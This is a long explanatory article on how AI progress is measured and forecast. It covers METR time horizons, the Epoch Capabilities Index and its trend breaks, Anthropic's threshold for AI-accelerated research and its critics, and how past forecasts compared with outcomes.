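An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's guesses for the longest tasks are too high, recent models' horizons are overstated while older models' are about right, so the trend looks faster than it is. The METR note credits this concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, and says it could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. The evidence for the seven-month doubling time is therefore stronger than the evidence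 for the 3.6-month one, which depends much more on long tasks.

Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those on its graph, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI notes that someone who had built the graph from chess in the early 1990s might have concluded that computers already had horizons of hours or days.

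Task length also becomes less clearly defined as tasks grow. Cotra argues that one person normally has to fix a small bug alone, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI systems that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any size, with some dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. Still, the step from two weeks to a year might need much less improvement than the number of doublings suggests.

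### Inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later, it published more detailed figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

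The two announcements are consistent, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon. But a reader who saw only the milestone would have rated the system much higher than a reader who saw the success rates.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures like these to argue that the best-known graphs of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do at work. In Naam's comparison of the same models, METR's trend implies an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Like Lee, Naam blames the gap on benchmarks' reliance on tidy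 tasks that are easy to mark.

One weakness of the comparison is that Naam inferred the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than using horizons METR had measured. A better objection is that OpenAI and METR may base task lengths on different people's times. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than it predicted from the staff's. If OpenAI rates a task by how long its own researchers need, it will rate the same work as much shorter than METR would. Adjusting for this difference alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

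Impossible tasks also affect time horizons, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. Suppose 15% of the assignments given to the earlier model with a one-hour horizon are bound to fail, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or a necessary file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. That requires odds of success of 16 to 1, so its 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to less than 4, while its 50% horizon falls only from 60 minutes to 42. If more than 20% of assignments were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

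OpenAI's figures look somewhat like this. Its agents succeed at nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, but they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, which are a tenth to a twentieth as long. In the four-task example, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. Many of the failures on short tasks therefore probably have little to do with length. They may come from missing context, unclear instructions or faulty assignments, all of which strongly affect a comparison at 80%.

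The reading that Naam attacks is still wrong. METR's number will badly mislead a manager who wants to know what to hand over to an AI, because that manager has to deal with missing context and unclear instructions. Naam's other finding could do more damage to METR's case, because it concerns the trend, which METR's researchers defend most firmly. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than that trend predicts. But four months is barely more than one doubling at the recent pace, and OpenAI says its staff have been giving agents increasingly complex work, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. If the slow growth lasts another year on comparable tasks, it will be strong evidence against using the graph to predict the automation of research.

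### Why hours and weeks caught on

The *New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its time horizon graph to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian cite both remarks, along with the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped direct climate policy. Moore's law and the Keeling Curve track things that people can count or measure physically, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

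The graph measures progress in a unit that outsiders already understand. Everyone has a sense of how much a person can do in a day, but a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means nothing to someone who has never seen the scale. Points such as "a day" and "a week" therefore become milestones, much like the frozen lake in the climate experiment, although nothing special happens to a model at 40 hours. METR also uses these units in its own judgements. When it could no longer set an upper limit on Mythos 5, it still wrote that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects "spanning multiple weeks".

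Nguyen and Fithian document one political use of the graph, which is advocacy. They write that it helped prompt calls for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. The slope is enough for that purpose, since a horizon that doubles every few months is cause for concern whether the latest model's horizon is 8 hours or 16.

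A legal threshold would require knowing a model's exact horizon. Suppose a law had required stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the best estimate, regulators would have had about six months to prepare. If it was 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval, they would have had ten and a half months. If it was 66 hours, the upper end, the model would already have crossed the threshold. A regulator who wanted to be confident of acting in time would have had to impose the safeguards at once, even though the best estimate was less than a third of the threshold.

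## The Epoch Capabilities Index and breaks in its trend

METR's graph gained no new points in the summer of 2026 because its tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less exposed to that problem. The research group Epoch AI builds it from dozens of benchmarks, so when the best models saturate one test, their scores on harder ones still differ. People also watch the slope of the index, because a sudden steepening could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic has a safety threshold for such acceleration, and in 2026 it had to decide whether a bend in its own version of the index meant that its models had reached the threshold.

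### Joining tests of different difficulty

Many models have no tests in common, because developers drop old benchmarks that have become too easy, and old models score close to zero on new ones. Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers, gets around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied the idea to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They give each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. In the standard form of the theory, the expected score is

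expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far below that point models score nothing, or whatever guessing earns, and far above it they all score close to 100%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb in between.

METR fits the same curve to its tasks. If ability is the logarithm of a model's time horizon, and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person needs, the two formulas are identical. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

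Suppose two models share only the middle one of three tests.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 27% | no score |
| Model B | no score | 73% | 18% |

In this example, every test has a slope of 0.1, and the middle test has a difficulty of 140. The logarithm of A's odds on that test is about −1. Dividing by the slope puts A's ability 10 points below the test's difficulty, at 130, and the same calculation puts B's at 150. Since A scores 82% on the easy test, that test's difficulty must be about 115, and B's 18% on the hard test puts its difficulty at about 165. The formula also gives the missing scores. B should score 97% on the easy test, and A should score 3% on the hard one. A third model that takes only the hard test and scores 50% has an ability of 165, so it can be compared with A even though the two took no test in common.

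The gap between A and B in this example depends entirely on the middle test. If that test's slope were really 0.05, the gap would be 40 points instead of 20. If some of its questions had leaked into A's training data and raised A's score to 50%, the gap would shrink to 10. The real index is less sensitive to any one test because Epoch AI normally requires at least four benchmark scores per model and estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.

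### What a point means

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. The gap between two models' scores predicts their relative success on tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a lead of 10 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7.

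The score does not measure usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees. Ho and colleagues also concede that a single number is too simple, since one model may be better at mathematics and another at code.

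### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted one straight line to those 17 scores. Then it fitted two lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and kept the date that left the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

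A trend line with a break always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise a model for each extra parameter. AIC favoured the break by about 13.5 to 1 and BIC by about 5.7 to 1. With only 17 data points, the usual small-sample correction would cut the AIC ratio to about 4 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The trend probably did bend, but the timing and size of the change are uncertain.

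Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a group of mathematics tests, the best predictions overall came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on a growth rate.

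A single straight line predicted best on a fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch AI had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. Still, the result suggests that the speed-up may be strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

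In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace of progress since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, beating the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. A year earlier, the top score was Gemini 3 Pro's 154. The 20-point gain over that year is faster than the trend, but it isn't enough to establish another break because it depends on two scores that are each uncertain by several points.

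### How a false break can appear

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the scores of companies' internal models rise by a steady 15 points a year. If a new record model comes out once a year, the best public score trails the internal models by half a year on average, or 7.5 points. If companies switch to monthly releases, the lag shrinks to less than a point. The best public score then gains about 7 extra points during the switch, although research has not sped up. Epoch AI guards against this by drawing straight lines between record scores, and its conclusions held.

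A single large jump is harder to rule out. If a company that usually gains 15 points a year builds one unusually large model that lands 8 points above the trend, it will have gained 23 points that year. A line fitted to that year would show progress at about one and a half times the old pace, even if the company then went back to gaining 15 points a year. Analysts would need results from later models to tell whether the slope had changed or the line had only shifted upward.

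The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If most of the harder ones cover coding and mathematics, and companies train their models hardest in those areas, the index will rise faster than the models' general abilities.

### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of if-then commitments, has thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and another for automated AI research. The research threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a doubling of the overall pace. In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, met this threshold.

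Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model used an in-house version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Scores had begun rising faster. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) if it is placed at Opus 4.6. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher figure is one jump expressed as an annual rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend.

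Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused a dramatic acceleration. It had interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it admitted it could say little publicly to support this. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found the contributions were smaller than first thought. It added that any AI help would have come from earlier models, not the one under assessment.

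Finally, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. It calculated that this gain would less than double the overall pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed.

### Redwood Research's objection

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticizes both the survey and the arithmetic. It points out that "four times as productive" could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean only that people would take four times as long over their current tasks without AI, many of which they would never have attempted without it. If the first,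 stronger meaning were true, the author would expect AI to match people at AI research in about two and a half years instead of five. The author guessed that the speed-up in that stronger sense was about 1.55 times.

To turn faster staff into faster progress, Redwood uses a simple formula. If staff work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research goes L^0.55 times as fast. Research produces about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs produce the remaining third. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

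(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

For L = 4, this gives about 1.8, close to Anthropic's threshold. Redwood says exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 are also somewhat plausible, and using either changes the result substantially.

| Exponent on labour | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

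Anthropic's tenfold gap implies that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, which would follow from an exponent of about 0.25. Redwood found that very hard to believe and asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it. The table shows that, with the same survey result, the threshold could be far away or already passed, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

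Redwood also thought Anthropic's point about earlier models supported the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found similar faults in an earlier document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small and coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. METR also objected that Anthropic overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

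### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Redwood had asked for outsiders to interview Anthropic's staff, and METR later did so. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and headcounts from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment and did not test the unreleased models.

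Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the index, the slope was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for errors in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

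Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much harder to explain the bend as a single jump at Mythos. A smaller change of slope is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fit the points well.

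METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now run far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

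The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The overall record also rose faster because OpenAI held it. Anthropic's scores showed no break then, but showed one of similar size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same training method. This would help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, since OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the baseline. METR offered other possible explanations for the drop, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

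Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the cause, which is the part of the finding the public graph supports least.

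The assessment also showed how much a small difference can matter when a measured value is near a threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below 2. Using the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, the private version also called it plausible that Anthropic had passed 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

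Whether AI had reached the threshold depends partly on whether Anthropic counts all of AI's effect on the pace of progress or only the effect added since the baseline period. If the pace has doubled since then and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. But AI was already helping during the baseline period. If it sped up progress by 10% then, its total effect is now a factor of about 2.0 (1.8 × 1.1).

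### A slope as a trigger

A limit on the slope of an index, unlike a limit on its level, can work without anyone knowing which score is dangerous. It compares a company's scores with its earlier ones, so an error common to every model's score cancels out, as it does with time horizons. It also targets the danger that AI will shorten the time available for making AI safe. Suppose each new generation of models is 10 points better than the last and its safeguards take six months to prepare. At 15 points a year, a generation lasts eight months and the safeguards are ready in time, but at 30 points a year it lasts four months, two fewer than the safeguards need.

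Measuring a growth rate takes time, though. Suppose each model's score has a typical error of 2 points, independent of the others. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of 2.8 points. If the models came out three months apart, the estimated growth rate has a typical error of 11 points a year, nearly as large as the old rate. If they came out a year apart, the error falls to 2.8 points a year, small enough to tell a rate of 15 from a rate of 30, but by then the faster pace has put scores 15 points above the old trend.

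Using many models at once makes an acceleration easier to detect. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But they simulated a single clean break, and real data have taken longer to interpret. METR dates the change at Anthropic to October 2025. Anthropic was still debating the bend in its index six months later, and METR published its estimate thirteen months after the change.

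The slope also changes later than its cause, because a model's effect on research shows up in the scores of its successors. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. Index scores can help answer only the second question, so they are not enough for a safety rule, which needs an answer about the present.

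The choice of baseline can also decide the result. The recent slope on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which is 2.1 times a baseline of 14 points a year and 1.8 times a baseline of 16. A company that had an unusually slow year before the rule began would therefore cross the threshold sooner than a rival now improving at the same rate. If the rule updated the baseline every year, a company could keep improving at 29 points a year and never trigger the rule again, however capable its models became.

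### Measuring the speed-up directly

Experiments on working researchers could give an earlier signal because they don't require waiting for the next model. Simple counts of output are a poor substitute for these experiments. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In informal polls in October, its staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that model improvement had become about twice as fast.

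A randomised trial comparing work with and without AI would be more convincing, but such trials have become difficult to run. METR's first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR could not simply repeat it. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and losing them probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could no longer tell how long each task took.

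METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them each eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives models extra training. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This is better evidence than a poll because the participants did not have to guess how much AI had helped them. But it was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI. If the result held for all research work, Redwood's formula implies that overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. METR could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the gains to track the cumulative gain. That would work only if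 the gains carried over to less well-defined tasks, and the errors in each comparison would compound.

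## Forecasts of AI progress scored against events

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace thirteen months after that pace had changed. Forecasters try to give advance notice by predicting both metrics and milestones. By late 2026, enough of the predicted dates had passed to score both kinds of forecast, and in most cases progress had been faster than predicted.

### Settling a question

Nobody can score a forecast unless its terms say what will count as the outcome. Forecasters call the final ruling the question's resolution. On Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' predictions, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first general AI. A copy of the question on a similar site, Manifold, gives the full terms. A single system has to:

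- pass a two-hour Turing test, exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to unmask it as a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given a suitable robot body and ordinary instructions
- average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

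The question resolves when a system demonstrates all four abilities, when its developers credibly state that it could, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it has, whichever comes first. A company's announcement could therefore resolve the question before any robot has built the model car. The question could also stay open after an AI can do most office work, because no robot can build the car. The wording differs between copies of the question. Manifold's copy also requires 75% on every MMLU subject, but a March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page, stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has no such minimum.

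The combined estimate on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025. It had moved to October 2033 by October 2025 and to September 2032 by March 2026. In December 2026 it was April 2030 again, although AI had improved greatly in those 22 months. A reader can't tell from the date alone whether forecasters had changed their minds about language models, robots or how the question would resolve.

A question about a metric also needs precise terms. For example, a question might ask for the best score by 31 December 2026 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems with known answers. The terms must specify which problems count, because Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025. They must also specify whose tests count. The record jumped from about 2% to about 24% in December 2024 when OpenAI announced results for its own o3 model.

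Ajeya Cotra had registered forecasts a week before that announcement, and later described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how they resolved. Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks in one benchmark, and its model solved 32. That is 82% of the tasks it attempted, but 80% of the full set if it would have failed the missing one. The difference would decide a question with a cutoff of 81%.

Cotra predicted that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion during 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion. The survey's organisers had supplied the starting figure, which may have been too low. A friend of Cotra's estimated that it was about $6.4 billion. Applying Cotra's expected growth rate to that baseline gives $24 billion, so the starting figure may account for a large part of the error.

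### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, made in August 2025 for an expert panel called LEAP.

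| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most on both benchmarks. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and the models came close to that more than three years early.

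Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10% to 20%. If a model starts at 10% and its odds double at regular intervals, its next scores are 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88% and 93%. A forecaster who extends the first step by adding eight points each time will be 28 points too low by the fifth. The same error in timing produces a much larger miss in the middle of the scale than near the top or bottom, so the 62-point miss on FrontierMath makes the forecast look worse than it was.

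Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Todd expected the frontier companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment so far.

In new forecasts on 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon reported by METR would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest METR had reported so far was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. On 5 March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, with ten months of the year left.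 Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if it could be measured.

METR's November update, at about a working week (40 hours), suggests that this correction went too far. Measured in doublings, the January forecast of 24 hours was closer to that figure than its replacement of 100 hours, at about three-quarters of a doubling away compared with one and a third. However, METR changed its tasks in between, and stronger models have come out since.

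Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was more accurate. Cotra predicted a score of 169 by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The 5-point error equals about four months of progress at the 15.5 points a year Cotra assumed. Cotra also used the index to forecast a FrontierMath score, estimating that a model at 169 would get about 85% on the original three tiers, then lowering this to 80% in case progress slowed near the top. This forecast was much closer than Todd's 32%, though Cotra had five more months of evidence and the record had already reached 40%.

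### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when an AI would win gold, and recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance of a gold by 2025 and a less than 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold. On 12 July 2025, Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* still stood at only 45%.

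A week later OpenAI announced a gold-level score. According to the conditions quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had the same two sessions as human contestants, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold level. Its systems had reached only silver in 2024, and Willison notes that people had translated the problems into formal language for them and that some solutions took up to three days.

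Christiano conceded, and the Manifold market resolved yes. Two other questions that sounded almost the same went differently. One betting market would pay out on yes only if either of two named prize organisations showed that an AI had won. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of that market's trades, shows that the last trades valued a one-dollar bet on yes at a tenth of a cent. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) accepted only open-source systems, so it was still open that August, with an estimate of August 2026. Yudkowsky had complained years before that an open-source requirement was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could keep a question from resolving yes after the ability existed.

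The choice of milestone also mattered. In 2025 the models won gold without solving problem 6, usually the hardest. Several systems got perfect scores in 2026, so two achievements that Christiano had thought similarly unlikely came a year apart.

Christiano calculated beforehand that if an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability (16% against 8%). If no AI had won gold, the observer's relative trust in Christiano should have risen only by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano also expected that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But Christiano thought the bet would reveal little about whether trends can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had hardly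 any trend.

### Were milestones harder to predict than metrics?

A 2022 tournament comes closest to a fair comparison of performance metrics and discrete milestones, because the same people forecast both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
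|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were more surprised by the medal than by any of the three test scores. Superforecasters had given the scores an average probability of 12%, about five times what they gave the medal. However, the medal is a single milestone, and the probability of a score depends on how wide a range of scores the question treats as one outcome. The medal may also have been harder than any of the tests, whatever form the question took.

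The largest error in Todd's review also concerns a milestone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when an AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. The error was much smaller for another milestone question. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) concerned the informatics Olympiad, and the Metaculus estimate of November 2025 was ten months later than the date the question resolved.

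Cotra set ten task milestones for 2026, giving each of five easier tasks about an 80% chance and each of five harder ones 20%. In August, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, but nobody had heard of one organising a 100-guest wedding. Several cases were unclear. Models had proved new theorems, which was most of what Cotra had meant by writing a publishable mathematics paper, but readers doubted that the models could explain the proofs well enough. Planning a child's birthday party seemed within reach, but there was no public example, perhaps because few people would set up an AI agent and pay for its computing to do it.

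The errors went the other way for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that metrics had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Small delays show up in metrics, but a grader can call a loosely worded description "on pace" even if it is a few months late.

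These data are not enough to determine whether milestones are harder to predict. There are too few data points, different people answered different questions, and many of the misses are not independent because they share a cause, the unexpectedly fast progress in reasoning models. The results also depend on which forecasts are included. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks especially high-profile public predictions, and by August 2026 four of the five that had been settled had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is small, but a sample made up only of predictions like these would suggest that people expect milestones too early.

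### How the AI 2027 authors turn a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to AI that outperforms people at everything. One is the Automated Coder, its current version of the superhuman coder milestone. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. No company is likely to face that choice, so it would be hard to establish publicly whether the milestone had been reached.

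In the basic method, forecasters extrapolate a metric, usually the time horizon, and choose the level at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder. They allow for the gap between tidy test tasks and real programming, in practice by setting that level higher.

The date depends heavily on that level. Suppose the 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| 80% horizon that counts as the milestone | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 5.5 months |
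|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 3.7 | July 2027 | around the end of 2027 |
| One working month | 5.8 | March 2028 | December 2028 |
| One working year | 9.4 | mid-2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years | 11.0 | December 2029 | April 2031 |

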